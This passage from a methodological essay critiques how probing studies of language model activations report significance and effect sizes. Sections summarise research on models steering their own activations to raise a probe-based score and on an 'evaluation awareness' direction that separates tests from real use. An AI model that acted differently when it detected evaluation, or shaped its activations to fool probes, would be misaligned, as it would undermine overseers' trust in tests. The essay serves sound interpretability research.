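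Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues disagreed with the preference for restrained probes. They argued that researchers estimating how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe they can find, since a weaker one only underestimates it. They proposed comparing the activations with a version that has some of the information removed. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes*, found that this method and control tasks mostly lead to the same choice of probes.

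Control tasks are also hard to apply to properties of whole sentences. A probe can predict a random tag for "dog" in new text because it saw the same word in training, but it can't predict a random label for a sentence it hasn't seen. A control task for truth would therefore amount to little more than shuffling the labels.

### Information beyond a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide new information in a layer. Suppose the input embeddings separate two classes with a d of 1, and a later layer also separates them with a d of 1, but based on different evidence with independent noise. Each probe is right 69 percent of the time, so the difference is zero. A probe with access to both would have a d of √2 and be right 76 percent of the time, so the later layer adds seven percentage points that the subtraction misses.

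Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced a method for this problem in *Conditional probing*. Let H(Y | B) be the average number of bits that the best available probe still needs to identify the label Y when it can read the baseline B. Let H(Y | B, R) be the same quantity when the probe can also read the layer's activations R. Then

information beyond the baseline = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R).

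The researcher trains one probe on the baseline and the activations, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The estimate is the difference between their held-out scores, which would be seven points in the example above.

Hewitt and colleagues used word embeddings as the baseline and found that part of speech and similar properties remain accessible at deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested. A deep layer may have lost information about which word it is processing, which hurts an ordinary probe, but still carry what the context reveals about the word's role. The conditional probe gets the word's identity from the embeddings, so it can use the contextual information in the deep layer.

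This doesn't contradict the theorem that processing can't add information about the input, because the formula measures only the information a given kind of probe can use. The estimate can also be negative, because adding thousands of activations gives the probe more opportunities to overfit.

Using a different baseline can change the conclusion again. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) measured how much each layer gains over the one before it. On their syntactic tasks, most of the gain came from the first few layers. Information that emerges early can still be present in much later layers, beyond what the embeddings provide.

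### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how many labelled examples a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020) tried to account for this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that one person has the activations and the labels while another has only the activations, and ask how many bits the first must send for the second to know all the labels.

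Without a probe, each of K possible labels costs log₂K bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags. If both people have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p costs only −log₂p bits. Confident predictions are therefore cheap when they are right and expensive when they are wrong. The two people can build the probe as they go:

1. Send a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at a cost of t₁ log₂K bits.
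2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use that probe to encode the next block, then return to step 2 until no labels remain.

The total is

description length = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next one. A property that the probe learns from few examples has a short description, because the predictions become good early.

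On layer 1 of ELMo, Voita and Titov's MLP reached 97.5 percent accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9 percent on a control task with random tags. The accuracies look fairly similar, but the description lengths were about 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. The longer description length reflects the much greater effort needed to learn the random tags, even though the probe could learn both tasks.

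Description length grows with the number of labels, so the total isn't an effect size. Dividing it by the number of labels helps, but the result still depends on the size of the dataset, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. If a probe learns quickly from one layer but does better on another given enough data, the first layer can give the shorter description on a small dataset and the second on a large one. Whitney and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much data a probe needs to reach a stated quality.

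### An untrained network as the null hypothesis

According to Méloux and colleagues, many improvements to probing are statistical fixes that researchers introduced case by case. They propose a test that works for any interpretability method and uses untrained networks as the null.

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis reported that some voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) significantly predicted what the photographs showed. The analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

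Méloux and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random ones, then ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model. Several principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on held-out data.

They call these correlations spurious, but the analogy with the salmon is only partial. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its significant voxels were false positives. Activations in a random network do depend on the input. The word "awful" changes a review's average activation, and a probe can learn to detect the change. Collecting more reviews would probably strengthen the result, and correcting for multiple tests wouldn't necessarily remove it. The error would be to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment. Méloux and colleagues say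 that the problems of interpretability are more fundamental than the uncorrected tests in the salmon study.

Their test works like a permutation test that randomises the network's weights instead of the labels. They compare the score of a probe trained on the trained network with the scores of new probes trained on 100 random versions of the network. They ran three experiments with this test.

The first experiment used linear probes to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT, with 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. Every layer beat random guessing by a large margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random networks at a threshold of 0.05. For every layer, at least five of the random networks did as well as BERT or better.

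That result doesn't show that training contributed nothing. The advantage over the random networks rose clearly in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have confirmed it there. But with only 100 random networks, no layer could have been significant after Holm's correction for BERT's 12 layers. For significance to be possible, the experiment needed at least 239 random networks or a maximum-statistic test.

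The second experiment used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset, to train part-of-speech probes on individual words. BERT's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier research. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage over those networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information can already be decoded from the token embeddings, and it remains decodable after a pass through random layers. A layer can therefore fail to beat an untrained network and still have very high decodability. In the invented example at the start, a trained layer with 94 percent accuracy would have an increment of zero over the untrained network. The increment matters to someone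 who wants to know what the network learned, but not to a user who only needs the tags.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents the locations of places. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had found that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from language models, and Méloux and colleagues reused their dataset of place names. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each name and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. In the random networks, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks, so the comparison tested what the blocks had learned.

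The raw embeddings already gave an R² of about 0.45, with a z of about 100 compared with guessing. This may be partly because names carry clues about location, as "San" and "Santa" often do. After the embeddings passed through random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference had a z of about 25.

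### How large is a z of 25?

Méloux and colleagues describe the comparisons in the first two experiments in terms of effect sizes and give z for the third. But readers can't tell from z how much better the trained network is without the spread of the null scores, which they would multiply by 25 to get the increase in R².

| Standard deviation of R² across random networks | Increment at z = 25 | R² of the trained layer | Compared with the raw embeddings |
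|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.405 | 0.045 lower |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.02 lower |
| 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.03 higher |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.18 higher |

All four rows have the same z, although the last row's increment is ten times the first row's. The last row's increment is probably too large, since Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. An increment of 0.05 would reduce the probe's typical error only from 79 to 75 percent of the error from always guessing the average location.

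A z of 25 over the random blocks isn't enough to support their conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry already in its embeddings. In the first two rows, the trained layer scores well above the random blocks but below the embeddings, so the trained blocks would only have lost less of the information than random ones do. Supporting the claim requires a direct comparison with the embeddings' 0.45, or a conditional probe that uses the embeddings as its baseline.

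The two z values can't be compared with each other either, because they have different denominators. The denominator is the spread of scores from guessing for the z of 100, and the spread of scores across random networks for the z of 25. Their ratio of four therefore doesn't mean that the embeddings contribute four times as much as the trained blocks.

There is a better case for calling z an effect size here than there was when the null came from guessing. Suppose the increment is Δ, the random networks' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and a test set of n items adds independent noise with variance s²/n to each score. Then

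z ≈ Δ / √(τ² + s²/n).

When the baseline is guessing, τ is zero and z grows without limit as the test set grows, but when the baseline is random networks, z levels off at Δ/τ. For example, suppose the trained network scores 82 percent and the random ones average 80 percent, with τ = 0.4 points. Then z is about 1.5 with 1,000 test items, 3.5 with 10,000 and 4.8 with 100,000, and it can't exceed 5.

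At that limit, z measures how unusual the trained network would be among random ones, but its size depends on how much the random networks differ. If τ were 0.1 points instead of 0.4, the same two-point advantage would have a limit of 20. High-dimensional random networks may behave very similarly when a probe averages over thousands of activations, so a tiny advantage can produce a very large z. A large advantage can also have a small z if the random networks differ widely. Reporting the advantage itself in accuracy or R², with a confidence interval, avoids both problems.

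Each of these comparisons also includes only one trained network. The random networks show how much scores vary between random initialisations, but not how much they would vary if someone trained BERT or Pythia again from a different starting point. A claim about what such training generally produces would need several trained networks as well.

### A perfect score for the wrong property

A probe can beat guessing and shuffled labels by the largest possible margin and still not detect what the researcher intended. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model, represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction, which applies a rule; induction, which generalises from observed cases; and abduction, which looks for the best explanation.

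The experiment used 250 deductive questions from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive questions from ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions) and 250 abductive questions from αNLI. At layer 32, a linear probe on the last token of the question identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent cross-validated accuracy. Accuracy was lower in all 5,000 runs with shuffled labels, so p was below 0.0002. The three classes also formed clearly separate clusters.

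But each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so a probe could succeed by recognising the benchmark. LogiQA questions include a passage of text, ARC questions are about science, and αNLI questions offer two answers instead of four. When Sahoo and colleagues dropped αNLI, leaving only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe remained almost perfect, which suggests that differences in vocabulary, style or subject were enough for it to succeed.

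They then tried to remove the influence of format. They predicted the activations from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, subtracted these predictions, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 33.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They conclude that the separation comes entirely from format.

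This last step doesn't rule out a representation of reasoning, because the source benchmark and the kind of reasoning split the examples in the same way. Subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts removes the average difference between the classes, whatever caused it. If the model did represent deduction and induction differently, the subtraction would have removed that difference too, and the probe would still have fallen to about chance. The analysis does show that the experiment can't distinguish reasoning from format, so the 100 percent result is no evidence for a representation of reasoning.

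Shuffling the labels among the three benchmarks, rather than among the 750 questions, would have exposed the problem, because each label belongs to a whole benchmark. Three labels can be assigned to three benchmarks in only six ways, and a probe that recognises benchmarks would be perfect under all six. The p-value would then be 1 instead of less than 0.0002.

One of the study's checks also seems to have gone wrong. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3 percent of the time, and they take this as a sign that the number partly separates the classes. But random guessing would also be right 33.3 percent of the time. A classifier that used the number properly would identify every αNLI question and guess between the other two benchmarks, which would make it right 66.7 percent of the time.

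They offer two further pieces of evidence that the model doesn't reason in three different ways. The first compares the model's written solutions with short descriptions of each kind of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended kind in 42.5 percent of cases, which they treat as only marginally above the 33.3 percent expected by chance. If all 750 solutions are independent, that is more than five standard errors above chance. The effect is weak but probably not due to chance, although differences between the benchmarks could also have produced it.

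In the second experiment, while the model was answering, they pushed its activations from the average for one kind of reasoning towards the average for another. This scored 40.0 percent on their measure of recovered accuracy, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for pushes in 20 random directions. The p-value was 0.286, which means five of the random directions did at least as well. With only 20 random directions, the targeted direction would have had to beat all of them to be significant at 0.05. The experiment therefore fails to show that the direction matters for reasoning, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

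A researcher could separate reasoning from format by collecting several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning, training the probe on some and testing it on the others. She could also write deductive, inductive and abductive questions about the same subjects, with the same number of options and similar wording. An accuracy of 60 percent on either test would be better evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning than 100 percent on three benchmarks that also differ in subject, format and wording.

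## Published probing studies: what their significance and magnitude figures show

Sahoo and colleagues' probe had a perfect score and a tiny p-value, but neither supported a claim about reasoning. In other studies, only one of the two figures supports the conclusion, and readers have to work out which. The recent papers below are examples, not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how common each practice is.

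### Requiring both significance and a margin

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, asked whether 25 language models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their main test data were 67 English datasets. Each covers one type of grammatical contrast and contains 2,000 sentences in matched pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They trained a difference-of-means probe on the last layer, using sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook rather than from the test datasets.

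For each model, they fitted 100 probes, each to a different random selection of 1,600 sentences, and compared them with null probes fitted to shuffled labels. By their rule, a probe succeeds on a dataset if it meets two conditions:

1. Its average accuracy over the runs is significantly higher than the null probes' average, according to Welch's t-test (which allows the two groups to differ in spread) with Holm's correction.
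2. Its average is at least 5 percent above theirs, which presumably means five percentage points.

The second condition comes from a control experiment. Both example sentences begin with "These dogs" and contain no error up to that point, so a probe on the activations at "dogs" has none to detect. Li and Kim trained probes at the equivalent position in the 40 datasets that mark where the error appears, and the results ranged from −2.62 to 1.65 percent. Li and Kim set the margin at 5 percent, about three times the highest result.

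This is a sensible way to set a floor because it captures errors from the whole procedure, including any that a formula would miss. But it doesn't account for misleading cues that appear with or after the grammatical error. Ungrammatical sentences tend to be less probable, for example, so a probe could be detecting low probability. Li and Kim tested this separately by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have dropped to chance or below, but the largest average drop in any model was 3.2 points.

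The margin does most of the work in this rule, because the first condition is easy to meet. The 100 runs differ only in their training sentences and all face the same test sentences, so, like repeated seeds, they aren't 100 independent experiments. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point for the real probes and 3 points for the null probes. With R runs of each kind,

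t = margin / √((1² + 3²)/R).

A margin of 1.65 points then has a t-statistic of 1.65 with ten runs, 5.2 with 100 and 16.5 with 1,000, even though the test set has not grown. If the 2,000 test sentences were independent, the accuracy would have a standard error of 1.1 points from the size of the test set alone, and the same margin would be only 1.5 standard errors above chance.

Welch's test also compares averages, whereas a permutation test measures how often a single null probe does as well as the real one. In this example, 29 percent of the null probes would beat the real probes' average, even though the t-test gives a p-value of about one in a million. With a margin of five points, about 5 percent would still beat it.

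### What a success rate leaves out

Under this rule, the smallest model, Pythia-14m, succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4 percent), and Qwen3-14B succeeded on 63 (94.0 percent). Every other model succeeded on at least 27. Li and Kim conclude that a wide range of models robustly encode grammaticality, with "clear representational separation" between the two kinds of sentence.

The success rate is the share of datasets that pass the threshold and doesn't measure how far they exceed it, so 94 percent success does not mean 94 percent accuracy. In a later experiment on five of the strongest models, successful probes averaged 66.6 percent accuracy on English and 61.4 percent on other languages. These averages exclude the probes that failed. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, 66.6 percent accuracy corresponds to class means about 0.86 standard deviations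 apart, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

There is good evidence that most of these models carry some information about grammaticality, but "clear separation" overstates the accuracy that one threshold achieves. Li and Kim point out that they deliberately chose a simple probe and didn't search for the best layer. A better-trained linear probe might be much more accurate.

Success rate and accuracy can rank results in opposite orders. Li and Kim compared probes at the word where the error becomes clear with probes at the final punctuation mark. On average, more probes succeeded at the punctuation mark, but the successful ones were more accurate at the error.

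The choice of task also affects the results. Researchers usually test a language model's grammar by checking whether it gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. The probe, which used a fixed threshold, generally did worse than this test. However, it had to judge each sentence alone, while the probability test compared two nearly identical sentences, which cancels out much of the effect of what they share.

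Li and Kim therefore also had the probe rank the sentences in each pair. Depending on the model, its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of the probability test to 6.9 points above it. The probe's relative accuracy improved with model size, and it outperformed the probability test in some larger models. Comparing the fixed-threshold results with the probability test would have suggested that the activations reveal less about grammar than the model's own probabilities do. For those larger models, comparing the two sets of rankings suggests the opposite.

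### Significant effects in both directions

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether language models can control their own activations. An earlier study had reported that they can, but its models could succeed just by writing suitable text. The researchers therefore told each model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. The score came from a probe on the model's activations, such as one for positive or negative sentiment. Some sessions rewarded a high probe output and others a low one. If a model controlled its activations, its probe output should end higher in the sessions that rewarded high output.

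The study ran 120 tests, covering four models, three datasets, five layers and two outcomes: the probe's output and the model's own answer when asked to classify the sentence. The independent unit was the sentence, with 256 in two datasets and 245 in the third. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 45 of the 120 tests were significant, and probably only two or three of those were due to chance.

Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control. The results were inconsistent, with 24 of 40 tests significant on the sentiment data but only 8 of 40 on true and false statements, and every effect size was below 0.5. When they repeated the experiment and told the models that the score came from a probe on their activations, 38 tests were significant.

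Their p-values support this conclusion even better than the effect sizes do. The tests were one-sided, so a p-value close to 1 means the difference went the wrong way. Of the 60 tests on probe output, 24 were significant in the expected direction, but at least 11 had p-values of 0.996 or higher. Tested in the opposite direction, those 11 would have had p-values of 0.004 or lower, and chance alone would rarely produce even one or two of them. The feedback evidently changed the activations, but often in the direction that lowered the score, which can't be seen from a count of significant results in the expected direction.

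The effect sizes are harder to interpret. For the probe's output, Aoki and colleagues divide the average difference by the spread of outputs across sentences, although their test pairs each sentence's outputs from the two sessions. The largest effect size (d) calculated this way in the repeat experiment was 0.25. That would mean about 79 percent of sentences shifted in the expected direction if outputs in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.95 across sentences, but about 60 percent if the correlation were 0.5. Readers therefore can't tell from d alone whether most sentences shifted slightly or the shifts were erratic.

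For the model's own answers, they use Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀.

The largest h in the repeat experiment was 0.49. An h of that size could mean that the share of sentences the model classified as positive rose from 50 to 74 percent, which few people would call small, or from 0 to 6 percent. The proportions themselves would be easier to judge than h.

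The probes used to produce the scores were also imperfect, with an average accuracy of 73 percent. Each was tested on 1,000 activations, but these came from only 20 sentences. If a probe's predictions for activations from the same sentence tend to be right or wrong together, its accuracy has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

### Identical p-values and very different results

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) uses 636 short sentences that express states of mind, from despair to compassion. Each sentence has a score from −5 to 5 and belongs to one of seven ordered tiers. Zhao trained linear probes on five kinds of representation to predict the score and the tier, then repeated the analysis with 200 shuffles of the labels.

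The table gives R² for the score and F1 for the tier. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged here over the tiers and weighted by their size.

| Representation | R² for score | F1 for tier | p-value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.791 | 0.715 | 0.00498 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.778 | 0.568 | 0.00498 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.762 | 0.699 | 0.00498 |
| MPNet | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.00498 |
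| MiniLM | 0.632 | 0.653 | 0.00498 |

As Zhao notes, all ten p-values are the lowest value that 200 shuffles can produce, so they can't be used to rank the representations. The representations can be ranked by magnitude, but the order depends on the task. Layer 24 of Qwen2.5 comes second for predicting the score but last for predicting the tier.

The shuffled labels are also an easy baseline to beat. A probe that used only the words and two-word phrases in each sentence had an R² of 0.444 and would very probably have reached the same p-value. The squared error that Zhao reports for this probe implies an R² closer to 0.37, so one of the figures may be wrong. The improvement in R² over this probe, between about 0.19 and 0.35, is better evidence that the representations capture more than vocabulary. On the 11-point scale, the best probe was typically off by about 1.3 points, compared with 2.9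 for always guessing the average.

Zhao concludes that the representations contain "statistically significant, spectrum-like organization" matching the labels. The magnitudes support a strong relationship with this set of labels. But as Zhao acknowledges, the sentences in the higher tiers may also use more reflective phrasing. A probe could detect that phrasing without detecting a state of mind. More shuffles would lower the p-values but wouldn't help determine whether the probe detects more than phrasing.

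Tiny p-values also accompany effects that really are small. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) studied network weights rather than activations, but the statistical problem is the same. Guan trained separate classifiers on successive periods of two datasets, Yelp reviews and the Reddit posts in Fakeddit. A hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into stretches of similar content, then grouped the periods into states using only the classifiers' weights. Guan wanted to know whether a classifier does better on other periods from its own state than on periods from different states.

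The measure is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, which ranges from 0 to 1. Guan first subtracts each test period's average score, because some periods are harder than others.

| Difference in macro F1 | Fakeddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Within states minus across states, adjusted for time between periods | 0.0270 | 0.0056 |
| p-value of the adjusted difference | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
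| Same difference, unadjusted | 0.1092 | 0.0184 |
| Unadjusted difference when equal blocks of time replace the states | 0.1041 | 0.0167 |

The adjusted Yelp difference is just over half a point on a 100-point scale. The Fakeddit difference is almost five times as large, but with 10,000 shuffles the two p-values are nearly the same.

The Yelp p-value is also probably too small. The data cover 56 periods, which form 3,080 ordered pairs, and Guan trained ten classifiers per period, giving 30,800 scores. For each length of time between periods, the test shuffles the labels "within" and "across" among the scores. But each period is in 110 of the pairs, so one unusual period affects many scores. A stricter test would keep the states as unbroken stretches of time and move their boundaries at random.

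The last row of the table matters most for the claim that useful states can be found in the weights. Dividing the timeline into equal blocks, without using the weights, reproduces 95 percent of the unadjusted difference on Fakeddit and 91 percent on Yelp. Guan describes the hidden Markov model's advantage as modest and says it only refines where the boundaries fall.

Guan also reports that this advantage is significant on both datasets (p < 0.0001), but the test is too easy to pass. Its null distribution reassigns periods to states at random, so each state becomes a set of scattered periods. Such groupings should have almost no advantage within states, which on Yelp would put them about 0.017 below the equal blocks. A hidden Markov model that did somewhat worse than equal blocks could therefore still look significantly better than the null, so the test shows only that unbroken stretches of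 time beat random groupings, not that these boundaries beat evenly spaced ones.

Another test on the Yelp data gives a significant result with the wrong sign. After controlling for time and differences in the mix of star ratings, Guan estimates that belonging to the same state changes macro F1 by −0.0003, with a one-sided p-value of 0.023 for a positive effect. The test compares −0.0003 with coefficients from shuffled data, which were centred further below zero. The distance from that centre would be a more useful effect size than the coefficient, which on its own suggests that sharing a state makes no difference.

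### Weak probes and strong interventions

So far, the magnitudes have mostly supported weaker claims than the p-values might suggest. But probe scores can be a poor measure of how much the activations affect behaviour, as in Huang and Chang's object-counting model. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues that Li and Kim cite, found that probing for syntax fails to explain how models perform on tests of specific grammatical constructions. Li and Kim's own results also vary by construction. In nearly all of their models, the probe ranked pairs better than probability did on some datasets and worse on others.

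Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report a more striking gap between probing and behaviour in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They asked two models to solve problems from 25 tasks, once by writing out their reasoning and once by answering directly. They then copied the activations from each token of the written reasoning into the last position of the direct prompt. They labelled those activations "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

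Linear probes, one trained per task to predict this label, had an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. All activations from a question were kept in the same fold. The lowest AUC was 0.52, for Qwen on the Causal Judgement task.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then used the same labels to change the model's answers. For each question, they took the average of its recovering activations and subtracted half the average of its failed ones. Before the model answered the direct prompt, they rotated its activations at the last position to point in the resulting direction. On Causal Judgement, Qwen's accuracy rose to 86 percent, compared with 56 percent for direct answers and 55 percent with written reasoning. Changing these activations therefore had a large effect even though the probe had scored near chance on them.

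The two results are compatible because the probe needs one direction that works on questions it hasn't seen, while the intervention gets a new direction for every question. Causal Judgement has only two possible answers, yes and no, and the recovering activations are those that push the model towards the correct one. A direction could then work for its own question even if no direction works for all of them. This can't be the full explanation, because the probes did much better on other tasks with two answers.

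The 86 percent figure depends on knowing each question's correct answer, so it does not estimate what the model could achieve without help. Mehrafarin and Konstas need the answer to build a question's direction, because they use it to decide which activations are recovering. Qwen's written reasoning on this task averages 217 tokens, which provides many chances to find activations that produce the right one of two answers. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, the benefit disappeared. Accuracy across the 25 tasks was 46 percent for Llama, the same as for direct answers, and 50 percent for Qwen, two points lower than for direct answers. The intervention is evidence that suitable directions exist, but the model would need some way to find them without the answer, which Mehrafarin and Konstas leave to future work.

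Their other results include both kinds of mismatch between strength of evidence and effect size. When they tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, the probes did better than chance in 587 of 600 pairings, but the average AUC between tasks of different types was only 0.65 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen.

They also report that probe AUC has no significant correlation with the model's accuracy on a task, and conclude that decodability doesn't depend on accuracy. But with only 25 tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in absolute value to be significant, and their largest was 0.31. If that correlation is positive, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.63, so a substantial relationship remains possible.

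### Below chance and barely correlated

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked in six models for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it it is talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the direction to separate 100 real user prompts from 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten samples of prompts.

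Every model's best layer had an AUC above 0.7, but at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUC fell below 0.5. Heidari and colleagues had fixed in advance which end of the direction stood for real use, so at those layers the probe tended to rank the prompts in reverse. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues did the same with negated sentences. With 100 prompts of each kind, an AUC of 0.3 would be nearly five standard errors below chance.

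Such a layer would support the claim that its activations carry information about a prompt's source. It wouldn't support the claim that the direction represents being tested, because in that case the benchmark prompts should fall at the "evaluator" end. The two sources probably also differ in subject and style, so even the AUCs above 0.7 may partly reflect those differences. Those AUCs are somewhat too high as well, because they come from the best of many layers.

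Heidari and colleagues next compared the probe's scores with what the models wrote. They collected three responses to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts, and another language model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. The strongest rank correlation between the probe's score and this rating, at any layer of any model, was below 0.19. They conclude that the two are only weakly related.

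A correlation of 0.19 sounds negligible, but most of the ratings were zero, which limits how large it can be. If a share p of the responses has a nonzero rating, and we treat all nonzero ratings alike, then

rank correlation = √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUC − 0.5),

where the AUC measures how well the probe picks out the responses with nonzero ratings. In Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation at 0.188, only 5.3 percent of responses had a nonzero rating. Even a perfect probe would have a correlation of just 0.39. If each response counts as a separate item, 0.188 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, similar to the AUCs that Heidari and colleagues treat as evidence that the models represent being tested.

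The correlation is also clearly different from zero. It is about six standard errors away even if we count only the 1,000 prompts as independent, though picking the best layer inflates that number.

A comparison with random directions does support their conclusion. In Qwen3-32B, a random direction had a correlation of 0.134 at its best layer, or an AUC of about 0.67 by the same formula. In four of the six models, the probe did worse than this baseline. The probe's direction therefore predicts the ratings little better than an arbitrary one, although the correlation would have passed an ordinary significance test.

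But adding the direction to a model's activations affected what it wrote. In three of the four models tested this way, pushing towards the "evaluator" end raised the average rating, by up to about 0.7 points in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. These pushes were strong, with the added vector as long as a typical activation vector at full strength. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses.

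## Guidance: how to write up a probing result

A correlation of 0.188 between probe scores and ratings of test awareness looked negligible until we calculated that even a perfect probe could only have reached 0.39. A good report should state that maximum so readers don't have to calculate it. It should also give the effect size in units they can judge, the range of effect sizes consistent with the data, and the baseline.

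### What the published guides recommend

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises reporting a headline comparison in this order: the absolute effect in natural units, the relative effect, the confidence interval for the difference, the conditions under which the result holds, and finally the p-value. Readers can get the substance of the result from the first three items, but they can't act on the p-value alone.

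The order suits probing well, although a relative effect can mislead without the absolute figures. The 1,000-class probe scored 50 times chance but was usually wrong. Similarly, a probe that improves from 97 to 98 percent accuracy removes a third of the errors but gains only one percentage point.

Méloux and colleagues focus more on what the number refers to, and want every interpretability paper to state its nulls, its uncertainty and the scope of its claim. They distinguish four problems: the estimate may vary between samples, even the best available explanation may fit poorly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the study may measure something other than what it claims to measure. The last problem occurs, for example, when a paper reports decodability as evidence that the network computes a property. Confidence intervals and corrections for multiple tests address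 only the first problem, so researchers could follow Krishnamachari's order perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

In the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, all the analyses they ran and every p-value they computed. In a probing study, that includes every layer, token position and type of probe they tried. Wasserstein and Lazar also reject conclusions based only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, but accept that practical decisions often require a yes-or-no answer.

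Stuart Hurlbert goes further in a comment on Amstat News' *ASA Releases ‘Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values’* (2016), arguing that researchers should never set significance thresholds or use the term "statistically significant". He also objects to the statement's description of a p-value near 0.05 as weak evidence, because evidence can only be weak compared with something else. Krishnamachari keeps the threshold but treats it as a screening step. Readers on either side can use a probing report that gives exact p-values.

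### When more data helps

Activations are easy to collect, so a researcher with a p-value of 0.02 could collect more data until it falls below 0.001. A good reason to do so is that a paper whose significant p-values mostly lie between 0.01 and 0.05 probably had too little data or reported its results selectively. If a study has an 80 percent chance of reaching p < 0.05, about three-quarters of its significant p-values will be below 0.01 and about two-fifths will be below 0.001.

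The trouble is that almost any difference becomes significant with enough data. For a probe with a true accuracy of 50 percent plus a margin m, the typical one-sided p-value reaches 0.001 when

n = (3.09 × 0.5 / m)².

| True accuracy | Independent items for a typical p of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 240 |
| 55% | 950 |
| 52% | 6,000 |
| 50.5% | 95,000 |
| 50.1% | 2.4 million |

A researcher who keeps collecting data will eventually reach statistical significance unless the effect is exactly zero. The effect is rarely zero, because a probe could detect even a slight difference in length between true and false sentences.

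If the number of shuffles or random networks limits the p-value, adding more sentences won't lower it. A p-value below 0.001 requires at least 1,000 shuffles or random networks.

Stopping as soon as the p-value is low enough also raises the risk of a false positive. If there is no effect and a researcher tests after each of 20 equal batches, she has about a 25 percent chance of seeing p < 0.05 at least once. With a threshold of 0.001, the chance is at most 2 percent, so repeated testing is fairly safe. The estimated effect size will still tend to be too high, because she is more likely to stop after a lucky batch.

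It is better to choose the sample size based on the precision it gives. Near 50 percent accuracy, about 9,600 independent items give a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus one percentage point. A narrow interval can show that an effect is too small to matter, which a small p-value can't.

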